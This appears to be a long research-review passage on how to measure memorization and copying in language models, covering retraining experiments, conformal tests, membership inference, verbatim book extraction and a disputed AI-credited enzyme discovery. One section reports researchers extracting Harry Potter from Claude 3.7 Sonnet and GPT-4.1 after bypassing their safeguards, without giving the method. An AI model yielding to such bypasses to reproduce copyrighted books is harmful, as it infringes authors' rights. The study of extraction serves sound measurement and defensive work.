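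But templates are a problem for the broader definition. One deleted sequence was a contents list that ran from "Problem 1" to "Problem 9", and its neighbors in the training data included a list that ran from "Article 1" to "Article 10". The two lists differ by only a few tokens, but a model could produce the numbering without having trained on either. A paraphrase, by contrast, may differ from its source in nearly every token. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to design a measure of similarity in meaning that doesn't confuse memorization with generalization.

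### Cheaper substitutes

Training hundreds of models is rarely practical, so researchers have looked for shortcuts. The shortcut closest to the original method is to split the data at random and train one model on each half, so that each text is in the training data of exactly one model. *TRAP* (2026) notes that the difference between the two models correctly estimates counterfactual memorization on average, if both models are trained the same way. For any one text, however, the estimate is as noisy as one from any single pair of runs.

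Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, avoid retraining altogether. Suppose a model continues "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". It may have memorized that sentence, but "John Doe" is also a common placeholder name that could follow many openings. Their measure asks how much more likely an ending is after its own opening than after other openings:

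ratio = P(ending | its own opening) / average P(ending | random openings from the training data)

They count a sequence as memorized only if the ending is likely enough after its own opening and the ratio is above a threshold. For example, suppose that a model gives both "John Doe" and a very rare name a probability of 5% after their respective openings. If "John Doe" has an average probability of 0.1% after random openings, its ratio is 50. If the rare name has an average probability of one in a billion, its ratio is 50 million. (These probabilities are invented.)

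To compare the measure with retraining, they chose 50 passages from Wikipedia that ended in a name. For each passage, they trained a small version of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) without it. They removed only that combination of opening and name, so the name could still appear elsewhere. The correlation between the logarithm of the ratio and counterfactual memorization was 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.54 to 0.83.

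Some of that agreement arises because both scores start with the log-probability of the ending under the original model. One subtracts its log-probability under the retrained model, and the other subtracts the logarithm of its average probability after random openings. If these three quantities were independent and had equal variance, the two scores would have a correlation of 0.5. Tiwari and colleagues recommend the measure for ranking sequences, not as an exact replacement for retraining, but it may be less suited to ranking sequences other than names than this recommendation implies.

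Tiwari and colleagues then applied the measure to OPT and Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters. In the largest models, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that would count as memorized under a simple probability threshold failed the new test. The highest figure was for four-token names, many of them names of famous people and places. About 40% also failed in a set of 50-token endings chosen because each full sequence occurred only once in the training data. These percentages depend on the threshold for the ratio, which the researchers set using text they considered easy to predict. That threshold does not guarantee a particular false positive rate.

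The measure can also be high when a model is not copying. The numbers from 31 to 40 are very unlikely after a random opening but almost certain after the numbers from 1 to 30, so the ratio of the two probabilities is enormous even though the model is only counting. Discounting common endings removes stock phrases, but not everything a model can predict from the prompt.

The sorting method of Prashanth and colleagues handles many such cases, since it puts simple patterns in the reconstruction category. But it sorts passages by number of copies first, so a numbered sequence with six or more copies counts as recitation. They chose six because a model's probabilities distinguish memorized passages from others fairly well when there are fewer than about six copies, but not when there are far more. Recollection, the category for everything else, is less convincing. Many of its passages are legal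 or religious texts, and the researchers suspect that the model was trained on other versions with slightly different translations or numbering.

In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier tested whether these categories correspond to differences inside the model. They trained image-recognition software on Pythia's attention weights, which record how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. If two categories involve different mechanisms, the software should be able to tell them apart. They used the F1 score, which is high only if the software finds most members of a category and makes few false identifications. The lowest score for any of the original categories, counting non-memorized text as one, was 64.7%.

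Dentan and colleagues got 89.0% with a simpler scheme, which classifies a completion as a *guess* if it follows a template or overlaps heavily with the prompt, and as *recall* otherwise. A list of file paths in a computer program therefore counts as a guess, although the earlier rules classified it as recollection. The researchers found no distinct mechanism for recollection and suggest that memorization after only a few exposures may be an illusion.

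Part of the improvement comes from having fewer categories, and the scheme was chosen as the best of 54. After adjustment for the number of categories, it still scored 83.6%, compared with 63.7% for the best scheme with one more category. But the rules are crude, because a completion can count as a guess when only about half of it overlaps with the prompt. The model still has to get the other half right, and may need memory to do so.

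No comparison with retraining is reported for either sorting method. The attention results show that the new categories look different inside Pythia, but they don't show that the model would still produce the guessed passages if it had never trained on them. Deleting a sample of each category from the training data and retraining one of the smaller Pythia models would test this with fairly little compute.

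### The limits of retraining

Training the 1.6-billion-parameter model once took Liu and colleagues the equivalent of eight days on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The computation needed rises roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so a model with 100 times as many of each would need about 80,000 chip-days, or 220 chip-years, for every retraining. Bordt and Pawelczyk reduced the computation per experiment by running ten at once. The ten experiments together changed only 1.8% of the training data, and tests found that they hardly affected one another. Retraining still requires the training data and enough chips, so outsiders usually have to compare the disputed text with text the model could not have seen.

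Results from small models may not carry over to large ones. Larger models memorize more, including more text that appears only a few times in their training data. They may also be better at reconstructing a passage from scattered evidence. Zhang and colleagues also trained their models on the same data 60 times, which encourages memorization. Developers of large models usually repeat most of their data far less.

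Even with unlimited computing power, researchers would have to decide what to remove. Deleting one copy of a novel leaves other editions, quotations in reviews, study guides and translations in the training data. If the retrained model can still produce a famous passage, it may have copied it from one of those. The experiment measures only the effect of the deleted copy, so finding little or no effect is weak evidence of independent generation unless the other versions are removed too.

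Removing more text makes the result harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues' strictest filter stopped almost all the completions but also removed nearly a third of the training data. A model trained on the remaining text might fail to complete a passage because the passage was missing from its training data, or because the model learned less about English and the world. Training a third model with the same amount of unrelated text removed would help separate these explanations. Developers who filter hazardous material before training face the same difficulty. A filter that matches words would also miss paraphrases, however strict it was.

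## Comparing training text with matched unseen text

Keeping the existing model and varying the text takes much less computation than retraining. An investigator tests the model on passages from its training data and on similar passages that were not in that data, then compares how readily it produces each. Cooper and colleagues turned this comparison into a formal test.

The "repeat after me" experiment shows why the unseen passages are needed. OLMo 2 copied Wikipedia openings from the prompt equally well whether or not it had trained on them, so a match alone doesn't show that the model learned the text in training. Earlier researchers knew about this problem and avoided it by allowing only short prompts, but they still got false positives from text that any model can continue, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or "I love you" repeated over and over. Comparing the training text with similar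 unseen text reveals all of these cases, because the model can easily produce the unseen text too.

### The conformal test

The test has five steps:

1. Fix the model, the prompts and the score. A typical score is the probability that the model continues the first 50 tokens of a passage with the real next 50.
2. Collect matched controls. These are passages that the model did not train on, chosen by the same rule as the suspect passage and similar to it in source, format and length.
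3. Decide how high a false positive rate is acceptable.
4. Score the controls and use that rate to find the threshold.
5. Score the suspect passage in exactly the same way, and claim memorization only if it scores above the threshold.

Steps 4 and 5 amount to calculating a conformal p-value and checking that it is no higher than the acceptable rate. For N controls:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the suspect passage) / (N + 1)

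With 99 controls, the p-value is 1/100, or 0.01, if none of them scores as high as the suspect passage, and 4/100, or 0.04, if three do. An investigator who accepts a 5% false positive rate can claim memorization if no more than four controls score as high, which means the passage must score above the fifth-highest control. An investigator who wants a rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 controls, because with 99 the p-value cannot fall below 0.01.

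The reasoning is the same as for the shuffled training order in Kuditipudi and colleagues' test. If the suspect passage is unseen and the investigator chose it in the same way as the controls, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 5% chance of ranking in the top five, whatever the distribution of the scores. Ties count against a claim of memorization, so they can only make false claims rarer.

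In the "repeat after me" experiment, the score is 1 for an exact copy and 0 for anything else. The model copied 70.6% of the unseen openings, so a copied training opening has a p-value of about 0.71, which is no evidence of memorization.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that if the suspect passage is unseen, nobody could pick out its score after shuffling it with the controls' scores. The investigator must also treat every passage the same way, with the same number of attempts for each.

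Even when the assumption holds, the false positive rate is an average over all the sets of controls the investigator might have drawn. With 99 controls and a 5% limit, 95% of those sets would have a true rate between about 1.7% and 10%. With Cooper and colleagues' 5,000 controls and 0.1% limit, the range is 0.03% to 0.2%.

The test's false positive rate is an average over passages, which matters more when a dispute concerns a single text. Suppose the suspect passage is a numbered list and the controls are ordinary prose. The list will probably score above the threshold even if it wasn't in the training data, because lists are among the few unseen passages that the test wrongly flags, so other lists would be much better controls.

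The guarantee doesn't cover false negatives. A passage that scores below the threshold may still be in the training data, and the model may have memorized it in a way that this prompt did not bring out. Exact matching is especially likely to miss memorized text, because one wrong token counts as a failure. Chen and Shokri, in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, count how many tokens in a training passage's ending are not the model's top prediction. They describe around 90% of training sequences as "partially memorized", with at least one such token. That description goes too far, because a model also predicts many tokens correctly in passages it has never seen, and their definition applies only to training text. But they recovered some ten-token endings that greedy decoding missed, in which one or two tokens were not the model's top prediction, by favoring tokens to which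 the model assigned unusually high probability compared with a reference model.

The guarantee also covers only one test at a time, so false claims accumulate in a large search. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false claim among 5,000 passages below 5%, an investigator would need about 100,000 controls.

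The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure aims only to limit the expected share of false claims among all the claims made. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and accepts the claims behind the first r p-values, where r is the largest number for which the r-th p-value is at most r × (acceptable share) / (number of tests). With 99 controls, 1,000 passages and an acceptable share of 5%, at least 200 passages would need the lowest possible p-value, 0.01, before the procedure accepted any. Cooper and colleagues discuss both corrections but apply neither, because they were testing passages already known to be in the training data.

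### Results on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues used this approach in their Wikipedia experiment with OLMo 2 32B. They took the training passages from entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data end, and the 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. The table covers endings of 10 and 50 tokens.

| What counts as a positive result | Length of ending | Training passages | False positive rate | Difference (points) |
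|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact greedy match | 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 5.70 |
| Exact greedy match | 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 0.70 |
| Probability above 0.95 | 10 tokens | 1.16% | 0.10% | 1.06 |
| Probability above 0.0000089 | 50 tokens | 2.74% | 0.10% | 2.64 |

(The false positive rate for 50-token greedy matches is double the raw rate of 0.02% because the formula adds one to the number of matching controls, which gives 2/5,001 instead of 1/5,000.)

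About a quarter of the ten-token matches (1.84/7.54) would be expected even if the model had never seen the text. These figures don't show which matches make up that quarter. Without unseen text as a control, a researcher would have counted all the ten-token matches as memorized.

Cooper and colleagues call the difference in the last column the calibrated memorization rate. With greedy matching, this rate is higher for short endings, but the false positive rates in the first two rows are too far apart for a fair comparison. The last two rows hold the false positive rate at 0.1%, and there the calibrated rate is more than twice as high for the longer endings. The model assigns probabilities near 1 to many short endings it has never seen, so a ten-token ending needs a probability above 95% to count as memorized. A 50-token ending needs only about 1 in 112,000, because unseen endings of that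 length almost never reach that probability.

The positive result in the last row has a likelihood ratio of about 27. At a base rate of 1%, just over a fifth of such results would be correct. The prior odds would be higher for most disputed texts, because people usually have some reason to suspect the texts they dispute.

Cooper and colleagues found 12 controls that contained older text reused in new entries, and ten of them had very high scores. At the strictest setting, where a passage has to beat every control, removing the 12 raised the calibrated rate from 0.44% to 3.06%. Contaminated controls therefore make memorization harder to detect, but they do not create false claims of it. Many of the deleted passages that Liu and colleagues' retrained models could still complete would make bad controls for the same reason.

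Larger models memorized more, at least when the test allowed more false positives. At a 10% false-positive limit, the calibrated rate for 50-token endings rose from 15.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model to 19.8% for the 13-billion-parameter one and 23.2% for the largest. At the limit of about 0.1%, the two larger models tied at 3.7%. These comparisons used the cleaned controls and sampled from the full vocabulary, so the figures do not exactly match the table.

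### Results on whole books

Cooper and colleagues also measured how much of a particular book a model has memorized. They chose four books from Books3, a collection of pirated books in Llama 3.1's training data, and paired each with a book the same author published after training ended. They then divided each book into heavily overlapping 100-token passages, gave the 70-billion-parameter model the first 50 tokens of each passage, and calculated the probability that it would generate the next 50.

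Overlapping passages from one book are not independent draws from a population, so the conformal guarantee does not apply. The threshold is the highest score in the unseen book, rounded up to the next power of ten. Coverage is the share of the older book's characters that fall in at least one 50-token ending that scores above the threshold.

| Book in the training data | Unseen book | Threshold | Coverage | Coverage with a threshold 100,000 times higher |
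|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | Almost none | Almost none |

A threshold that depends on one passage in one book is fragile. The four thresholds differ by a factor of up to a million, so a different control book could easily have given a different answer. But raising the threshold 100,000-fold (last column) removes less than a fifth of the coverage of each of the first three books, which is reassuring. *Killer Instinct* is a false negative for membership, because the model trained on it but only one passage in the book scored above the threshold.

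Because the threshold is the highest score in the control book, a single quotation in that book can make the comparison useless. *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeats lines from *The Hunger Games* as well as the lines from "The Raven". If the model gives one of those lines a probability close to 1, almost nothing in *The Hunger Games* can score higher, and the model will appear to have memorized nothing. Cooper and colleagues used Claude to search the web for the sources of the highest-scoring control passages, and a person checked every match before removing it.

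This cleaning would set the threshold too low if it removed a predictable phrase that the author wrote independently. The researchers also left quotations in the older books, so some of the coverage may be text that the model learned from another source.

### Memorized text that is too unlikely to extract

Although 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* scores above the threshold, Cooper and colleagues estimate that the model could produce only 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 attempts. The rest of the text above the threshold is far more probable than comparable unseen text, but still too improbable to appear in practice.

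A user needs about 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of producing a passage at least once, where p is the passage's probability on each attempt. A passage at the threshold of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. For a 95% chance of appearing within 100,000 attempts, a passage needs a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵.

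The gap is less surprising when expressed per token. A 50-token passage has a probability of 10⁻²¹ if its tokens have a typical (geometric mean) probability of 38%, and 3 × 10⁻⁵ if they have a typical probability of 81%. Apart from quotations, no passage in the unseen novel exceeded 38%. A passage from the older novel at 60% is therefore good evidence of memorization, even though the model would almost never get all 50 tokens right in one attempt.

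Cooper and colleagues want to reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that scores above the threshold and has a realistic chance of being generated. That chance depends on how hard someone tries to extract the text. Allowing up to five token edits raises the extractable share of *The Da Vinci Code* from 12.3% to 18.7%. A search method that keeps many promising continuations at once recovered 10.4% of the book exactly with about as much computation as 20 ordinary attempts, including some passages that 100,000 random attempts would probably miss. All these figures apply only if the user already has the preceding 50 tokens of the novel.

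The 68.5% figure is more relevant to whether the model learned from the book, and the 12.3% figure to whether users are likely to extract the text. The calculation also shows that any passage the model is likely to produce within 100,000 attempts is at least 30 quadrillion times more probable than the most probable unseen passage in the comparison. This answers the objection that a random generator will eventually produce any text.

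### What bad controls do

The conformal test is a form of membership inference, which uses a model's behavior to work out whether a text was in its training data. Researchers proposed many such tests for language models in 2023 and 2024. Several seemed to work well, mostly because the unseen texts used as controls were badly matched to the training texts.

The simplest of these tests, or "attacks", checks whether the model predicts a text unusually well. Others try to adjust for texts that are easy to predict, by comparing the model with a second one or by measuring how much ordinary file compression shrinks the text. Min-K% Prob uses only the least likely tokens, on the theory that an unseen text will contain more tokens to which the model gave a very low probability. Researchers usually report an attack's AUC, the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random unseen one.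 Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five attacks on Pythia. The Pile, Pythia's training collection, includes a randomly chosen part that the model never trained on. The researchers first used Wikipedia articles from this part, then replaced them with articles written in August 2023 or later, more than three years after the training articles. The table gives the AUC for the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters.

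| Attack | Unseen articles from the same period | Later unseen articles |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictability | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Comparison with a second model | 0.579 | 0.796 |
| Comparison with file compression | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Comparison with slightly altered text | 0.520 | 0.626 |

Both columns used the same model and training articles, so the improvement came entirely from the choice of unseen articles. Later articles mention people, events and terms that are absent from the training data, which makes them harder to predict. On average, 39.3% of the seven-word sequences in the unseen articles from the same period also occurred in the training data, compared with 13.9% for the later ones. Duan and colleagues concluded that thresholds based on the later articles detect a text's date rather than whether it was in the training data.

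Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) made the same point without using the model in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. WikiMIA, a popular test set, uses Wikipedia pages on events from before 2017 as training text and pages from 2023 onward as unseen text. At a 5% false positive rate, the best published attack caught 43.2% of the training pages. A program that only looked for dates in the text caught 52.3%, and one that counted words caught 94.7%. Das and colleagues beat the best reported attack without using the model on all eight test sets they tried.

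The attacks may have detected something besides dates, but their scores on these test sets are not evidence that they did.

Matching the dates more closely helps, but small differences remain. When Das and colleagues compared scientific papers from February and March 2023, the later ones were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4", released that March, or a label for submissions to a conference with a March deadline. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) examined two groups of old Project Gutenberg books matched by original publication date. A word-counting program could still separate the groups almost perfectly, because the website had changed the standard text at the start and end of its files. After they cut the first and last tenth of every book, the program still had an AUC of 0.89, partly because spellings such as "mediæval" were more common in one group.

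Meeus and colleagues found that neither the original attacks nor five newer ones did significantly better than chance on random splits of the Pile, where the word counter also did little better than guessing. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) reports that the AUC of Min-K% Prob fell from nearly 0.7 on WikiMIA to about 0.5 on a random split of Wikipedia. On two other parts of the Pile, the AUC was close to 0.4, so the attack tended to pick out the unseen texts as training data.

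Removing every unseen text that overlaps with the training data can create a new mismatch. When Duan and colleagues kept only the medical papers that shared no more than 20% of their seven-word sequences with the training data, the AUC of Min-K% Prob rose from 0.512 to 0.792. Papers with so little familiar wording are unusual, and Meeus and colleagues' word counter distinguished them from the training papers with an AUC of 0.78. An investigator therefore has to balance the risk that controls sharing text with the training data are not unseen against the risk that strict filtering leaves controls that no longer resemble the suspect text.

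### How well matched are Cooper and colleagues' controls?

Cooper and colleagues' Wikipedia controls are also newer than the training passages, though by a few years at most. If the 2024 passages are harder to predict because of their date, the threshold is too low and the true false positive rate is higher than stated. The researchers acknowledge this risk, which matters more for passages just above the threshold than for exact 50-token matches, since a somewhat more familiar topic would not normally let a model correctly predict 50 tokens in a row.

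One way to measure the effect would be to score both sets with an older model whose training data end before 2021. Neither set would be in that model's training data, so a large difference between their scores would have to come from the text itself. A word-counting program like the one Das and colleagues used could check for such a difference with even less computation.

The books provide some evidence against a large date effect. *Killer Instinct* came out in 2006 and its control in 2025, yet the two had nearly the same distribution of scores. If newer prose were always much harder to predict, the older book should have scored higher even without memorization. But this is only one pair of thrillers, and the result may not apply to Wikipedia, where new articles are often about new events.

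Good controls do not always exist. There can be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so anyone testing for memorization of the originals has to use less similar text, such as recent detective fiction by other authors. Cooper and colleagues consider this acceptable if the investigator describes the controls and limits the claim accordingly. The evidence for a famous story may be strong enough to be convincing even with loosely matched controls, but a score just above the threshold would not be.

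### More recent membership tests

Better attacks can do more than the 2024 results suggested. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that attacks which train their own reference models can succeed on pretrained language models. The strongest compare a model's score on a text with the scores of models trained with and without it, much as in counterfactual memorization. This solves the problem of the numbered list, because the list is equally easy for every model in the comparison to predict. But it again requires training many models, which takes a lot of compute.

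*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) matches the texts more closely by using a copy of the model saved partway through training. Texts the model had already processed count as training data, and texts still to come count as unseen. Both groups come from the same collection, so a test can't exploit differences in date or source. This works only for open models whose developers have published the training data and intermediate versions.

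In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2 with carefully matched training and unseen texts. The best attack had an AUC of 0.68. Mathematical training data were much easier to detect than other kinds, and results improved with model size up to 13 billion parameters but not beyond. Deliberately mismatching the two groups of texts changed the AUC of attacks that need no labeled examples by as much as 0.42, more than twice the best attack's advantage over guessing.

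An attack with an AUC of 0.68 gives modest evidence about any one text. If the scores in both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, the attack would correctly identify only about 5% of training texts at a 1% false positive rate, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 5.

However, AUC can also make a useful test look worthless. Suppose a model has memorized 2.6% of its training passages so well that they outscore every unseen passage, while the other 97.4% score no differently from unseen text. The AUC would be only 0.513, close to what Duan and colleagues found for the simplest attack on Wikipedia. But a passage that outscored thousands of well-matched controls would be strong evidence of memorization. Near-chance AUCs are therefore compatible with Cooper and colleagues' results, and the share of training texts caught at a very low false positive rate is a better measure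 for showing that a model has copied.

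## Overlap found in deployed models and in disputed discoveries

Outsiders who suspect a deployed model of copying can rarely retrain it or compare token probabilities. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep their training data and model weights secret, and usually hide the token probabilities too. Outsiders can only send prompts and search for text that matches the answers.

That is enough to show that an output matches an earlier text, and repeating the prompt shows roughly how often it does. Finding no match is much weaker evidence. A passage that never appears in 100 attempts could still have up to about a 3% chance of appearing on each one, and most of what Llama 3.1 had memorized of *The Da Vinci Code* was far less likely to appear than that. Developers also block some matches. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni,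 Rando and colleagues (2025) sometimes got a "recitation" error from Gemini 1.5 instead of an answer, and OpenAI's models occasionally stopped mid-sentence.

Outsiders can still use controls, such as texts that came out after training ended or the work of people who do the same task.

### Matches in ordinary use

Aerni and colleagues measured how much models reproduce existing text when nobody is trying to extract it. They gave 3,696 prompts to models from 2024 made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The prompts covered 15 kinds of task, including creative writing such as satire, argumentative writing such as film reviews, and expository writing such as tutorials.

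Because the researchers could not see the training data, they searched 10 terabytes of web text collected up to March 2022. Their main measure, the overlap rate, is the share of an answer's characters in runs of at least 50 characters that appear word for word in that collection. Fifty characters is eight to ten words of English. They discounted any text the model could have copied from the prompt.

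The average overlap rate ranged from about 7% for the Gemini models to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. Aerni and colleagues found similar rates in about 73,000 real conversations with older models. Overlap varied more by task than by model. Encyclopedia entries had an average overlap of more than 27%, while half of the short stories written for prompts from a Reddit forum contained no match.

Only about 2.5% of answers contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes, which is too long to be a coincidence. But many of the shortest matches were stock phrases, such as Llama's "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which are likely to appear somewhere in 10 terabytes of text.

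For comparison, the researchers took human texts posted after the models' training ended: stories for 1,000 of the Reddit prompts, answers to 1,000 requests for a simple explanation, and 4,388 IMDb reviews of popular films. The models wrote on the same prompts, questions and films. The median overlap rate for people was zero in all three groups, so at least half of the human texts had no 50-character match. The models' median was as high as 7.5%.

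Film reviews were an exception, with a human average of over 7%. Aerni and colleagues checked the 135 reviews that overlapped with the web collection by at least 80%, and found that 101 copied older IMDb reviews and 21 copied reviews from other websites. This copying made the models look more original by comparison, so the researchers expect the real gap between people and models to be larger than the one they measured.

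The human baseline is good evidence that people seldom produce a 50-character match by accident in these kinds of writing, but it does not show that the models' extra matches came from memory. People on Reddit write informally, make typos and tell personal anecdotes, whereas chatbots write smooth, conventional prose. A chatbot that always chooses the most common phrasing will match more web pages than a person does, even if it has memorized none of them. The right comparison would be with a similar model that had never seen the matching pages, rather than with human writers.

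Aerni and colleagues came closer to such a comparison when they asked the models for news articles about real events. The overlap rate was almost twice as high for events that happened before training ended as for later ones. If the articles were otherwise alike, about half of the overlap for the earlier events would have occurred even if the models had never read about those events.

However, the web collection ended before the later events happened. A sentence naming the people and places involved could match a page if the event was in 2019, but rarely if it was in 2024, whether or not the model had memorized anything. Part of the difference may therefore come from the collection. A newer collection covering both sets of events would remove this problem.

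Telling the models not to reproduce existing text lowered the average overlap rate for Llama 3.1 from around 16% to around 6%, but the models still occasionally reproduced passages of 600 to 700 characters. This suggests that much of the average overlap is conventional wording that a model can easily vary, and that the longest matches have a different cause.

### Whole books from production models

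In January 2026, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues released *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, in which they tried to extract as much text as possible from four commercial systems. They gave each system the opening of a book, asked for the continuation, and then repeatedly asked for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers got around their safeguards.

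To score the results, the researchers looked for long blocks of nearly identical text that occurred in the same order in the output and in the book. They divided the total length of these blocks by the length of the book. Short matches, the kind most likely to arise by chance, did not count. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| System | Safeguards bypassed | Share of the book recovered |
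|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% |

Coincidence cannot explain any of these figures, since even GPT-4.1 reproduced about 3,000 of the novel's roughly 77,000 words in long blocks. The prompts cannot explain them either. Unlike in the Llama 3.1 experiments, the researchers supplied only the book's opening, and each system then had to continue from its own output. This weakens Haviv and colleagues' objection that the person doing the extraction contributes too much of the text.

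The researchers used different settings for each system, and GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue, so its 4.0% is a minimum. The table therefore can't be used to rank the systems by how much they had memorized. The results also don't show which copy of the novel a system learned from. It could have been a purchased e-book, a pirated file or many long excerpts on fan sites. The source would matter to a court considering how the developer got its data, but it doesn't affect whether the system copied, because all of these sources derive from the novel.

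Lemley and Cooper think near-verbatim output of this kind is similar enough to infringe, because copyright doesn't require exact duplication.

### Research ideas in new words

A model can also copy an idea in completely different words. None of the measures above would detect this, and it is much harder to distinguish from independent work.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to examine 50 research documents written by AI systems, mainly proposals for new projects. They told the experts to look for existing work that each document resembled, whereas earlier studies had asked experts to rate how novel such proposals seemed. The experts judged that 24% of the documents either paraphrased an existing paper, matching its method step by step, or borrowed heavily from one. The researchers who wrote the source papers confirmed these cases, and none of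 the documents credited its source.

Because the sample had only 50 documents, the true share could be from about 14% to 37%. Gupta and Pruthi also tested automatic plagiarism detectors on proposals known to be plagiarized, and the detectors missed too many to be a reliable substitute for the experts. Ordinary detectors look for shared wording, which a model changes when it paraphrases.

A close match in method does not prove copying. Researchers on a popular topic often have the same idea within months of one another, and a model trained on the same background papers could produce it independently too. The experts were also told to search for a source, which made them more likely to find accidental resemblances.

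Two controls would help to separate copying from convergence. The first is to mix unlabeled proposals by people with the model's and have the same experts search equally hard for the sources of both. The second is to look for proposals that closely match a paper that came out after the model's training ended. If nobody had circulated the work earlier, the model cannot have copied it, so the rate of such matches would show how often a model reaches somebody else's idea independently.

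In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) tested an AI system on an unpublished result. They had spent years working out how a type of mobile DNA spreads between species of bacteria, and they gave the system the question before publishing their answer. Its top-ranked hypothesis matched the mechanism they had confirmed in experiments. This is evidence that a model can reach an unpublished finding, but a well-chosen question narrows the possible answers considerably, and earlier papers on the same DNA may have supplied parts of the answer.

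### The disputed enzyme system

A similar but unplanned match occurred in September 2026. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the discovery of a system in the DNA of bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The system consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene, and a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, a bacterial defense system that biologists adapted for gene editing. Anthropic named the new family ART, for "array-associated reverse transcriptases", and credited the discovery to Claude, with only "high-level direction" from its scientists.

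Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who had studied the same system at the University of Copenhagen, questioned this account in a New York Times story, which also ran in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre said that Claude's finding matched the Copenhagen team's unpublished work. Anadolu Ajansı's summary of the Times story, *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*, reports that Mestre suspects Claude benefited from that work and asks whether it reached the result by its own reasoning or was partly guided by the team's work.

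**Access.** Anadolu Ajansı reports that the Copenhagen team had worked on the system for four years and had regularly used Claude for the last three. Mestre said the team had given Claude important findings about the enzyme. That shows Anthropic's servers received the information, but not that it reached the model or the people who ran the search.

Anthropic denied both routes. It said it had not trained Claude on users' input, its molecular biology team had no access to such records, and it knew of no earlier published work describing the system. The first statement is worth checking against the team's accounts, because in 2025 Anthropic began asking people with individual accounts whether it could train future models on their chats. Unpublished results can also spread through conference talks and conversations between colleagues, but there is no public evidence that this happened here.

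**Similarity.** Anthropic has released a preprint, but the Copenhagen team has published nothing, so outsiders have to rely on Mestre's opinion that the findings match.

Even a perfect match would be weaker evidence of copying than a perfect match between two songs, because both teams were describing something that exists. If the enzyme, its partner gene and the repeats do sit next to one another, every accurate description will mention them. Laboratory work has since supported part of Anthropic's description. *Anyone, Anywhere Can Be An Experimental Biochemist* (2026), a post on the blog Omics! Omics! by an employee of the biotechnology company Ginkgo, reports that colleagues there tested several of the predicted enzymes and found that they can copy RNA into DNA.

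Shared mistakes and arbitrary choices would be much stronger evidence of copying. If both teams had misplaced the same gene boundary or used the same odd cut-off to define the family, the DNA would not explain the agreement.

Both teams may have drawn on a common source. The most obvious is the DNA itself, which both could have examined in existing databases. Earlier papers are another. In *An AI Went Looking Through DNA and Found Something Humans Had Missed*, Manney (2026) quotes Anthropic acknowledging that previous studies had identified the reverse transcriptase. Anthropic claimed only that Claude "appears to be the first" to notice the repeats and the partner gene. Anyone who already knew about the enzyme and looked at the DNA beside it might have seen them.

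**Independent discovery.** Anthropic's case depends mainly on its record of the search. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes that record in some detail. The scientists asked Claude only to search 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for unknown systems built around a reverse transcriptase. Claude agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, over 949 sessions. They recovered about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases and filed 19 reports for people to review. One agent found ART during a side investigation. While reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye", then counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature.

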